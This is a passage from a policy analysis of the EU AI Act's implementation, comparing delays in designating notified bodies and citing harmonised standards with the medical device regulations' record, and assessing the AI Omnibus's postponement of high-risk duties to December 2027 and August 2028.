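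The bodies also change how they count. The running total of first-time quality management certificates fell from 7,069 in October 2025 to 6,060 in December, which could only happen if someone revised it. The Austrian National Public Health Institute attributes the drop to a few bodies that changed their method. Total output also appears to have fallen, from 2,676 certificates between June and October 2025 to 503 in the next four months, but at least one body revised its figures in that period too. Team-NB's survey is also inconsistent, with 2,104 IVDR certificates for 2025 in one chart and 2,500 in another. Differences of a few hundred certificates between two rounds are therefore weak evidence of a change in output.

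The queue is even harder to measure. Subtracting certificates from applications gives almost 15,000 for the MDR in February 2026, but 9,724 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates. The total also includes applications that a notified body refused or that the manufacturer withdrew or transferred. A manufacturer that moves from one notified body to another can appear twice.

Refusals are rare, at 989 out of about 32,000 applications. The most common reasons are that the product lies outside the notified body's designation (30%) and that the application is incomplete (25%). Only about 6% of the reasons concern a lack of resources at the notified body. That figure understates any shortage, because a short-staffed body can make applicants wait or decline to quote for the work, and the surveys exclude contacts before a formal application.

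Manufacturers caused some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies report that more than half of the submissions they receive are complete, and the Commission found that manufacturers and notified bodies account for almost equal shares of the time a certificate takes. Notified bodies were the bottleneck at first, but by 2025 the people and companies the Commission consulted no longer saw capacity as a main problem for medical devices. It was too early to tell for diagnostic tests. At the end of that year, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 48 of the 52 MDR bodies were taking new clients. The transition was still unfinished, however, and 22 of them reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients from the directives had moved all the intended devices to the new law.

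### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a national notifying authority first checks that an applicant for designation is independent of the companies it will assess and has staff who understand AI. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have a short period to object. This procedure should be simpler than the MDR's because it has no joint team of experts.

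The designation of certifiers under the AI Act started late because many countries had not appointed the authorities that run it. The deadline for appointing them was 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before. When the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, it listed delays in designating both authorities and certifiers among the problems that put the law's application at risk. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes the same delay for bodies that want to assess medical devices containing AI.

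There appears to be no official count of AI Act notified bodies comparable to the medical device surveys, and the number is probably very small. The clearest sign of progress came in March 2026, when the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric AI systems, such as facial recognition. Accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, but the national authority must still designate and notify it. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* describes the company as "officially authorized" on the basis of this earlier step.

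The AI Omnibus is meant to speed up designation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) lets a body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law such as the MDR make one application and go through one assessment. A body already designated under a product law can use the same route and reuse its existing documents. One AI Act designation then covers all the listed product laws under which the body is designated. The combined procedure is available only if the product law itself provides for it.

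Lawmakers also added a list of codes that define what a certifier may assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to types of technology, such as generative AI or systems that process images. An authority can therefore limit a certifier to technologies that the certifier understands. Experience with the medical device codes suggests that some combinations of codes will attract few certifiers.

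The most important change allows a body already notified under a product law to assess the AI in products covered by that law before it is designated under the AI Act. The body must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028, and the earlier procedure must have checked its independence and expertise against specified parts of the AI Act. It is unclear how many bodies will meet the second condition, because most medical device bodies were designated before anyone had reason to test their knowledge of AI.

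The preamble and the binding text also differ on how long existing bodies have this power. According to the preamble, they should have it for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which means until January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Read literally, it lets a body that has applied in time continue to assess AI while the authority considers its application. Much of the forecast for August 2028 depends on whether authorities accept that reading.

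### Whether 605 days are enough

There are 605 days from 6 December 2026 to 2 August 2028. The table shows when a body that applied on 6 December 2026 would obtain its designation if the AI Act procedure took as long as the medical device procedures.

| Basis | Days | Designation | Days after 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest IVDR case | 686 | 22 October 2028 | 81 |
| Latest MDR case | 745 | 20 December 2028 | 140 |
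| MDR average | 1,041 | 12 October 2029 | 436 |
| IVDR average | 1,166 | 14 February 2030 | 561 |

Every date in the table falls after the deadline, even before adding time for certification. If a new certificate again takes 13 to 18 months, then to be ready on time a manufacturer needs a contract with a qualified body by July 2027 at the latest, or by February 2027 if certification takes the full 18 months.

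Team-NB reached a similar conclusion in a statement on the AI Omnibus. It argued that a one-year extension did not make up for almost two years in which authorities had done little to prepare for designation. It expected the procedures to begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. A start on 1 March 2027 would leave 520 days to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB thought it unlikely that both would happen in time and predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline, followed by "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". It added that late standards would make each assessment more complex.

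Team-NB's members have an interest in a lighter procedure, since they must go through it. But the medical device record supports their estimate of how long designation takes, and the association was asking for faster preparation as well as describing a risk to its own business. Its prediction is weaker on the power of existing bodies to assess AI without a new designation, which the statement does not discuss. The statement also refers to the list of codes as a proposal.

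Designation could also be faster under the AI Act than the table suggests. Most of the likely applicants are established certifiers with offices, procedures and auditors, whereas the MDR required every body to be designated again under much stricter rules. The AI Act also omits the joint assessment. That may save less time than it seems, because the two slowest steps under the MDR involved the applicant and its national authority, and the AI Act relies on national authorities too. Some of these authorities are new, and several may receive their first applications at about the same time.

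For products, 605 days is probably too short for most bodies to obtain a full designation and complete a normal round of certification. It may be enough if the bridge works as the article's wording suggests. Manufacturers could then keep their current notified body, which would add the AI requirements to an assessment it already carries out.

### Which AI systems need a certifier

The main objection to comparing the two laws is that the AI Act depends much less on certifiers. Nearly all the uses listed in Annex III fall under internal control, in which the provider checks its own system, draws up the documentation and declares that it complies. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not need a notified body on 2 December 2027, so a shortage of notified bodies cannot keep its product off the market. The IVDR, by contrast, made notified bodies necessary for most diagnostic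 tests.

Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need outside assessment. The Omnibus lists three kinds: remote identification, categorisation of people, and emotion recognition. A provider of such a system can still choose internal control if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. If these do not exist in time, it must use a notified body. The provider therefore faces a serious problem only if both the standards and the certifiers are late. That is quite possible, since 2 December 2027 is only 361 days after 6 December 2026, and the product-law bridge does not help a certifier that assesses only Annex III systems.

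The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for assessing some biometric systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This adds no assessment capacity, because the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies designated under the AI Act.

AI inside regulated products depends more on certifiers, but the Omnibus limits demand here too. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. They also confirmed that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body where the product law lets it rely on harmonised standards instead. But the manufacturer has that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, so late standards would send more products to certifiers.

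The exemption for existing systems further reduces the initial rush. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin, identical units sold later need no new certificate. Demand will therefore come from new models and major redesigns, and a manufacturer that doubts it can get a certificate in time has a strong reason to launch before August 2028.

The drawback of self-assessment is that nobody outside the company checks the system before sale, which shifts the burden to market surveillance. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars also object to outside certification by private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. As far as delay is concerned, though, self-assessment clearly removes a bottleneck.

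The objection is therefore largely right about 2 December 2027. The certification record gives little reason to expect a delay for recruitment or credit software, though it gives more reason to expect one for biometrics. The objection is only partly right about 2 August 2028, because medical devices that contain AI and already need a notified body will still need one, and that body must be competent to assess the AI.

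A shortage that affects only some products can still delay a deadline. Lawmakers could give more time only to biometric systems or to AI in medical devices, much as they did for one group of class I devices in 2019. If AI Act designations are late, lawmakers could also extend the transitional arrangement for existing notified bodies beyond January 2028, which would be easier than postponing the duties. A forecaster who looks only at the two headline dates would record no delay in that case.

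## Technical standards: promised and delivered

Late standards would increase the AI Act's need for certifiers, and the EU has been slow to deliver standards for medical devices. When the MDR began to apply in May 2021, the EU had cited no standards under it, and five years later it had cited fewer than a quarter of those it had requested. Lawmakers gave missing standards as a reason for postponing the AI Act, but never as the main reason for moving an MDR date.

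### From request to citation

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission, which lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. For medical devices and AI, the request goes to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, which can refuse it. If they accept, a committee of experts drafts the text. National standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, with twelve weeks to comment and vote. The committee works through the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks that it covers the legal requirements before citing it in the Official Journal.

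EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete all these steps. It covers the quality management system a provider needs for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The dates below come from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), Smith's newsletter piece *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

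| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Months since request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | 22 May 2023 | 0 |
| Original deadline | 30 April 2025 | 23 |
| Revised deadline | 31 August 2025 | 27 |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 29 |
| Public enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 32 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 37 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 38 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 41 |

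Drafting took 29 of the 41 months. Handling the comments and holding the formal vote took almost five, and the Commission's check took three.

The original deadline was unrealistic. CEN's median time from request to finished standard is 28.5 months, according to a 2017 CEN document that Kilian and colleagues cite. The Commission allowed 23 months, though the field was new and the law was not yet final. A planner using the median would have expected a typical standard in October 2025, and EN 18286 took nine months longer.

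The European Commission's check of standards used to be a bigger obstacle. It relied on outside consultants. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that quality problems were commonly found only when a standard was up for citation, which led to rejections or further revision. For AI, the Commission uses its own staff. Seven officials observe the drafting committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. This probably helps explain why EN 18286 passed the check in three months.

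Closer scrutiny of AI standards may improve them but is unlikely to speed up their delivery. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in the *James Elliott* case, that the Commission must monitor work on standards in detail and confirm that the final drafts comply with the law. Pressure for scrutiny is also growing. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

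### The medical device standards

Formal drafting of standards under the MDR could not begin until almost four years after the law entered into force in May 2017. In October 2020, the European Commission was still circulating a draft of its request to the standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec. That draft was its third attempt, and Medtech Insight's *Key Changes In Commission’s Latest Draft EU Standards Request To CEN/Cenelec* describes an industry "keeping their fingers crossed" that the bodies would accept it. The Commission issued the final request on 14 April 2021, six weeks before the MDR applied, and cited the first standards on 16 July, seven weeks after it did.

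The standardisation request originally covered 228 standards for the MDR, with a deadline of 27 May 2024. The Commission amended it on the day of the deadline. Casus Consulting (2024), a regulatory consultancy, reports that the list grew to 277 standards, 226 of them revisions of existing standards, and that the new deadline is 27 May 2028.

The counts in the next table come from the European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024), Medtech Insight's *EU Harmonized Standards Continue To Trickle In Under MDR*, Casus Consulting (2026) and MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026). The October 2025 figure is the January 2026 total minus the twelve standards added that month.

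| Date | MDR standards cited | Share of those requested |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021, when the MDR applied | 0 | 0% |
| October 2024 | 26 | 9% |
| Mid-2025 | 32 | 12% |
| October 2025 | 36 | 13% |
| January 2026 | 48 | 17% |
| June 2026 | 65 | 23% |

The IVDR did better in relative terms, with 15 of 49 requested standards cited by October 2024 and 23 by mid-2026.

The Commission has sped up, citing 29 MDR standards in the eight months to June 2026, more than in the first three years. Even at that rate, it would cite the last of the 277 in spring 2031. To finish by May 2028, it would need to cite about nine a month instead of between three and four.

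In its 2024 presentation, the European Commission blamed its own long procedures, trouble with the consultants, a lack of experts and money at CEN and CENELEC, the need to coordinate with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and court rulings. In March 2024 the Court of Justice decided that the public must have free access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC, which earn money from selling standards, sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their copyright. The dispute matters a great deal for medical devices, where many European standards are adopted versions of ISO texts.

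Manufacturers still got certificates. The MDR requires them to take account of the "state of the art", so they could follow a recent international standard that the EU had not yet cited and argue to their notified body that it was good enough. Smith describes this practice as a response to the delay, and official guidance on medical device standards, revised in 2024, has a section on the state of the art. By June 2024, notified bodies had issued 8,900 MDR certificates and the EU had cited about 26 standards.

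The low count also makes the gap look worse than it was. By May 2024 the cited standards included the one on risk management, which is relevant to every device, whereas many of the missing ones cover a single type of product. The standard for hearing aids, for example, was cited in April 2026. Manufacturers can work without a cited standard, but they have to persuade their notified body case by case. In its presentation, the Commission calls the shortage of standards one of the most significant problems in implementing both laws.

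### The AI Act's standards

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee for AI, in June 2021. More than 300 experts from over 20 member states work in it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its request for standards covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By October 2026 the Commission had cited a standard in one of these areas.

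JTC 21's total output is a misleading measure of progress. According to a 2026 factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. But the published documents highlighted in the factsheet include technical reports, such as one on environmentally sustainable AI, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. None of these gives a provider a presumption of conformity.

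Smith attributes the delay to the committee's size and diversity, which make agreement slow, and to the request for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". Medical device committees mostly had an older text to revise, whereas JTC 21 often has to settle questions that engineers have not yet agreed on, such as how to measure bias. Some of these questions involve fundamental rights.

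In October 2025, after the revised deadline had passed, the standards bodies adopted a measure to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on an AI standard has a positive result, they can publish the standard without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. The national bodies still held a formal vote on EN 18286, the first standard that could have skipped it, so the measure saved no time there. Either the enquiry result was not good enough or the committee preferred to deal with the comments first.

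The committee's forecasts have a mixed record. In March 2025 it expected the vote on EN 18286 in late July 2026, and the vote closed seven weeks early. It expected the vote on the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, in mid-July 2026. But iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft entered its public enquiry only in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date for that stage, and gives January 2027 as the expected publication date. A vote on a standard for managing bias was forecast for June 2024, but the standard was still being drafted nine months later.

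### How much time firms will have

The AI and MDR standards programmes had made similar progress at the same age. Forty-one months after requesting AI standards, the Commission had cited a standard in one of the ten areas. At about the same point in the MDR programme, it had cited 9% of the requested standards. If AI standards kept to the MDR's pace, fewer than a quarter would be citable by late July 2028, days before the AI Act's second date.

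That comparison is probably too pessimistic. The AI list is much shorter, the Commission issued its request over a year before the law entered into force, and its staff have been reading the drafts. The MDR percentages also depend partly on old product standards that nobody is in a hurry to revise. EN 18286 is a better guide, and it took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. The table applies that interval to other standards, rounding the remaining time to the nearest month.

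| Standard | Citation | Months before 2 December 2027 | Months before 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 14 October 2026 (actual) | 14 | 22 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 21 April 2027 | 7 | 15 |
| A draft entering enquiry on 6 December 2026 | 20 November 2027 | 0 | 8 |
| The same draft, with no time spent on comments or a formal vote | 3 July 2027 | 5 | 13 |

The cybersecurity date is fairly robust, because adding the Commission's three-month check to the expected publication date also gives mid-April 2027. The last row is a best case, since it assumes that a positive enquiry leads straight to publication.

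Kilian and colleagues estimate that firms need at least 12 months to implement the standards. They interviewed 23 organisations, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and most considered the original deadline of August 2026 impractical. Several said that, in their experience, complying with a single standard, such as ISO's information security standard, typically takes a year even with outside help. At the time, firms expected to have six to eight months between the citation of the standards and the deadline.

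By this measure, only EN 18286 arrived early enough for December 2027. Any other standard had to arrive by 2 December 2026 to leave 12 months. The cybersecurity standard would leave seven months, about the same gap that companies called too short in 2025, even though lawmakers have since postponed that date by 16 months. The August 2028 date allows more time. A standard that takes as long as EN 18286 did after its enquiry opened would leave 12 months if its own enquiry opened by 18 August 2026, as the cybersecurity standard's did.

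The 12-month figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from companies that benefit from later deadlines. Kilian also runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Firms can also start preparing from draft standards. Some growing start-ups in the sample had been preparing since mid-2023, and medical technology companies used to regulation were more confident of meeting the 2026 date. Twelve months is a reasonable estimate for a small company new to product regulation, but probably too long for an established manufacturer that has followed the drafts.

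### Whether late standards move dates

No standards had been cited under the MDR when it reached its application date, or under the AI Act when it reached its original one, 2 August 2026. The MDR went ahead, but lawmakers had postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties a few days before that date. Although this comparison is rough, it shows that late standards are not enough on their own to delay an application date.

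Late standards contributed to the delay of the AI Act. The Commission originally proposed that the duties apply only once supporting tools, including standards, were available, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. In the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council name the "delayed preparation of standards" as one cause of a heavier burden than expected, alongside late national authorities and certification frameworks. Because all of these were late at once, the text does not show whether missing standards alone would have led to the delay. The EU also delayed cybersecurity rules for radio equipment while their standards were unfinished.

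The most plausible explanation for the difference is that medical device makers had a substitute and AI providers do not. ISO and IEC had published device standards for decades, and notified bodies knew how to judge them. The obvious candidate for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the AI Act's quality management requirement.

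In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested what a provider can do in the meantime. They rebuilt facial emotion recognition software from an art installation and assessed it with a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version failed, partly because its data had too little information about people's age and ethnicity to test for fairness. After they improved the data and the model, the software passed on reliability and fairness, the only two of six dimensions they examined. The exercise improved the system, but they concluded that such a questionnaire cannot replace harmonised standards. Without those standards or common specifications, a notified body must assess emotion recognition software.

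Providers assess most other Annex III systems themselves, so a missing standard does not block a sale, although the provider bears the risk that an authority later disagrees with the assessment. Late standards are therefore a weaker reason for delay than missing certificates, but lawmakers accepted them as a reason in 2026. If most of the ten areas still lack a cited standard in mid-2027, companies will be able to make the same argument again.

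### Common specifications as the fallback

The Commission could also fill the gaps itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. One condition for adopting them is that the standards bodies have missed the Commission's deadline, which they did in August 2025.

A second condition for adopting common specifications is harder to satisfy. According to a legal commentary that Kilian and colleagues cite, the Commission cannot adopt them if it expects a harmonised standard within the time adoption would take. The cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027, which probably rules out common specifications for cybersecurity. A standard that always seems to be a few months away can block this fallback for as long as the delay lasts.

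Where no standard is in sight, the Commission would have to write common specifications on questions that 300 experts have not managed to settle, although it could draw on their drafts. Companies need time to implement common specifications, just as they do standards. To give them 12 months before the August 2028 deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the specifications by 2 August 2027. It is already too late to give them a full year before the December 2027 deadline.

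## What has happened to the AI Act's own dates

The AI Act is the first test of whether the medical device record carries over to AI. More than a dozen of the Act's dates have now passed or moved, and events have followed a similar order to those under the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission and the member states missed deadlines for their own preparation, and lawmakers then postponed the company duties that depended on it. A pandemic contributed to delays in the medical device rules, but it does not explain the delays to the AI Act.

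### A scorecard of the dates set in 2024

The 2024 text set deadlines for companies, member states and the Commission. The table follows the *Implementation Timeline* (2024), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compiled as the law entered into force. One more deadline, for guidance on reporting serious incidents, comes from activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. Slippage is the number of months, rounded, from the 2024 date to delivery or the new legal date. "Not scored" marks administrative duties for which compliance is hard to establish.

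| Duty | On whom | Date in 2024 text | Outcome | Slippage (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the authorities that protect fundamental rights | Member states | 2 Nov 2024 | Not scored | |
| Prohibitions and AI literacy | Companies | 2 Feb 2025 | Held | 0 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Commission | 2 May 2025 | Missed; published 10 July 2025 | 2 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | Companies | 2 Aug 2025 | Held | 0 |
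| Appoint national authorities | Member states | 2 Aug 2025 | Missed by most | 9 or more |
| Set penalties; report on authorities' resources | Member states | 2 Aug 2025 | Not scored | |
| First yearly review of the prohibitions | Commission | 2 Aug 2025 | Not scored | |
| Guidance on serious incidents | Commission | 2 Aug 2025 | Missed; draft on 26 Sept 2025 | 2 (draft) |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 Feb 2026 | Missed; draft on 19 May 2026, final planned for end of 2026 | 11 (planned) |
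| Template for monitoring systems after sale | Commission | 2 Feb 2026 | Missed, then moved to 2 Sept 2027 | 19 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | Companies | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Dec 2027 | 16 |
| Transparency duties | Companies | 2 Aug 2026 | Held | 0 |
| Machine-readable marking by existing content generators | Companies | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Dec 2026 | 4 |
| One regulatory sandbox per country | Member states | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Aug 2027 | 12 |
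| High-risk duties, Annex I | Companies | 2 Aug 2027 | Moved to 2 Aug 2028 | 12 |
| Duties for older general-purpose models | Companies | 2 Aug 2027 | Unchanged, not yet due | |
| Existing high-risk systems used by public authorities | Companies and authorities | 2 Aug 2030 | Unchanged, not yet due | |
| AI in the EU's large IT systems | Operators | 31 Dec 2030 | Unchanged, not yet due | |
| Evaluations and reports | Commission | Aug 2028 to Aug 2031 | Not yet due | |

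None of the six scored dates for public bodies held. Three of the six for companies held, and the other three moved.

The most damaging missed deadline was probably the one for the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, because a company without them may not know whether it has any duties. The Commission was due to publish them six months before the duties were to begin. A week before that deadline, a senior official, Renate Nikolay, signalled a delay and said the guidance had to provide legal certainty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The draft came out on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), 75 days before the duties were originally due to start. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines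 on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that the draft covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed, so some companies had less than three months' notice that they might be affected. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*.

Member states were also late in appointing national authorities. Almost nine months after the deadline, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026) listed only six countries that had completed or largely completed the task: Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta. The site is anonymous and its count may be off by a few, but the general picture is probably right, because lawmakers cited late national authorities as one of their reasons for the AI Omnibus.

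The table understates the delay for AI in regulated products. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system was exempt from the new duties if it was on sale before 2 August 2026 and its design did not change significantly afterwards. The Omnibus ties this cut-off to the new application dates, so for products it is now 2 August 2028. The cut-off has therefore moved by 24 months, while the duties have moved by 12. For example, the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump that first goes on sale in March 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027 under the old rules. Now the maker can go on selling the same model indefinitely, unless public authorities are meant to use it, in which case the 2030 deadline applies.

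That 2030 deadline was already in the 2024 text, but it is sometimes mistaken for a new concession. The law firm Cooley, for example, lists it as an extension from August 2026.

### What started on time

The duties that kept their original dates are ones that companies can meet without a certificate or a harmonised standard. The prohibitions are the clearest case. A company complies with the ban on social scoring by not selling or using such a system, so it has nothing to submit to a certifier. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 even though the Commission did not publish its guidelines on them until 4 February, according to the law firm Arendt.

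Providers of general-purpose models deal directly with the AI Office, without a notified body in between. The code of practice was ten weeks late but still arrived 23 days before the providers' duties began. These duties were also easier to start on time because the Commission could not fine providers in the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the date originally set in the law.

Most transparency duties began on the same day. Companies must label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company can do all of this with a notice or a label. The Commission published its guidelines on these duties less than two weeks before they applied, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida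 sulla trasparenza* (2026).

Lawmakers delayed only the most technical transparency duty, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it as artificial. Systems already on the market got four more months to comply, while new ones had to meet the original date. The voluntary code on how to mark output came out on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duty applied to new systems.

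The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, 131 days after publication, and Cooley points out that it has no exemption for systems already on the market. Some providers must build technical safeguards to comply, but lawmakers did not make the ban's start date depend on a standard.

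The AI literacy duty also started on time. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council have since weakened this duty in the Omnibus. Companies must now "take measures to support" literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Parliament and Council argued that the old duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones.

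### How the Omnibus became law

Industry and several governments pressed for more time throughout 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, but less than five months later the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The official denial was therefore poor evidence that the date would hold, even though it came fairly close to the decision.

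The dates below come from the regulation itself, European Parliament (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament's final position replaced its March amendments.

| Step | Date | Days before 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 19 Nov 2025 | 256 |
| Parliament adopts amendments | 26 Mar 2026 | 129 |
| Political agreement | 7 May 2026 | 87 |
| Parliament's final vote | 16 June 2026 | 47 |
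| Council's final decision | 29 June 2026 | 34 |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 | 9 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 6 |

The Omnibus took 247 days from proposal to publication, whereas the slowest medical device amendment took 168. It was also published closer to the deadline it replaced than any of those amendments. Even the MDR's pandemic delay, which lawmakers passed in three weeks, appeared 32 days before its original deadline. If the Omnibus talks had run two weeks longer, the Annex III duties would have started with no cited standards, and lawmakers would have had to suspend rules already in force. In practice, companies could be fairly confident from 7 May that the delay would happen, since Parliament and the Council rarely reject a deal their own negotiators have made.

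The process was slow partly because the Omnibus did much more than move dates. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also had to settle the new prohibition, the AI Office's powers and the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring registration for systems that fall under an Annex III heading but whose providers judge them not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement and only simplified the form. Most of the medical device extensions were narrower, and an AI amendment that only changed dates could probably pass much faster.

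Some of these other changes reduce the number of products that will ever face the high-risk duties. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product law requires an outside assessment. Legislators specified that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. They also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of the radio spectrum. The Omnibus exempts such products from the high-risk duties, so the new date does not affect their makers.

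### From a trigger to fixed dates

The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), made the start of the duties depend on a Commission decision confirming that enough support for compliance was available, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If no decision came in time, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

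The trigger would have guaranteed companies some time to use the standards once they existed. The latest possible dates were a safeguard against an open-ended wait like the one for EUDAMED, the medical device database.

Legislators removed the trigger and kept the two latest dates, so the AI Act's current deadlines are the ones the Commission had proposed as a backstop. The preamble contains reasons for postponing the duties but none for dropping the trigger. The best argument for fixed dates is certainty. With a trigger, a provider of recruitment software might have learned its deadline only six months ahead, although many firms say they need a year to apply the standards. The Commission would also have been judging whether its own preparations were adequate.

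Legislators gave up a small chance of an earlier start. To start the Annex III duties before December 2027, the Commission would have had to issue its decision by about the beginning of June 2027. An early start for Annex I would have required a decision by the beginning of August 2027. In October 2026, a cited standard covered one of the ten areas, so the Commission could have met those dates only by accepting guidelines or common specifications in place of most of the standards.

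The dates first appeared in November 2025 and did not change during eight months of negotiation, although the cybersecurity standard fell further behind in that time. They do not look like a fresh mid-2026 estimate of when everything would be ready, which matters for a forecast. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now puts the full roll-out at 2 August 2028, a year later than an earlier version did, but it contains no new dates for the standards.

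The Omnibus does little to make public bodies finish their work on time. Under the preamble, the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place "in due time", which is not a binding deadline. The articles do set dates for some tasks. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The second date leaves companies three months before the Annex III duties begin. If that guidance were 106 days late, as the draft high-risk guidelines were, it would appear on 17 December 2027, after the duties had begun.

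### The case for delay and the case against

The companies behind the open letter argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI. Cooley describes a more specific complaint from industry and member states, that companies had no settled way to show that they complied. The Commission's own scientists at the Joint Research Centre had given this complaint some support, since they considered it crucial that the standards be published before the high-risk duties took effect (European Parliament, 2025). Legislators then wrote that delays to standards and authorities threatened to raise compliance costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

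Digital rights groups such as the European network EDRi opposed the Omnibus because people would go without protection for longer. A job applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 cannot rely on the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply, but they do not require the provider to test and document the system before selling it.

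Another criticism is that more time alone solves nothing. The certifiers' association Team-NB made this point about designation, and the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes it about the law as a whole. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo wants lighter rules, whereas EDRi wants the existing ones enforced, so they would disagree about almost any alternative to delay.

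The case for delaying the August 2026 deadline was strong. Standards and final guidelines were missing and most countries had no authority in place, so few companies could have been sure of meeting the duties and few regulators could have checked. The case was weaker for Annex III systems than for products, because most Annex III providers assess their own systems and existing systems are exempt. A company could have used the drafts and documented its reasoning, at some legal risk. But the critics are right that the delay does not fix the underlying causes. Those lay mostly with the standards bodies, the Commission and national governments, and the Omnibus gives each of them more time without any penalty for using it badly.

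### Medical devices between Section A and Section B

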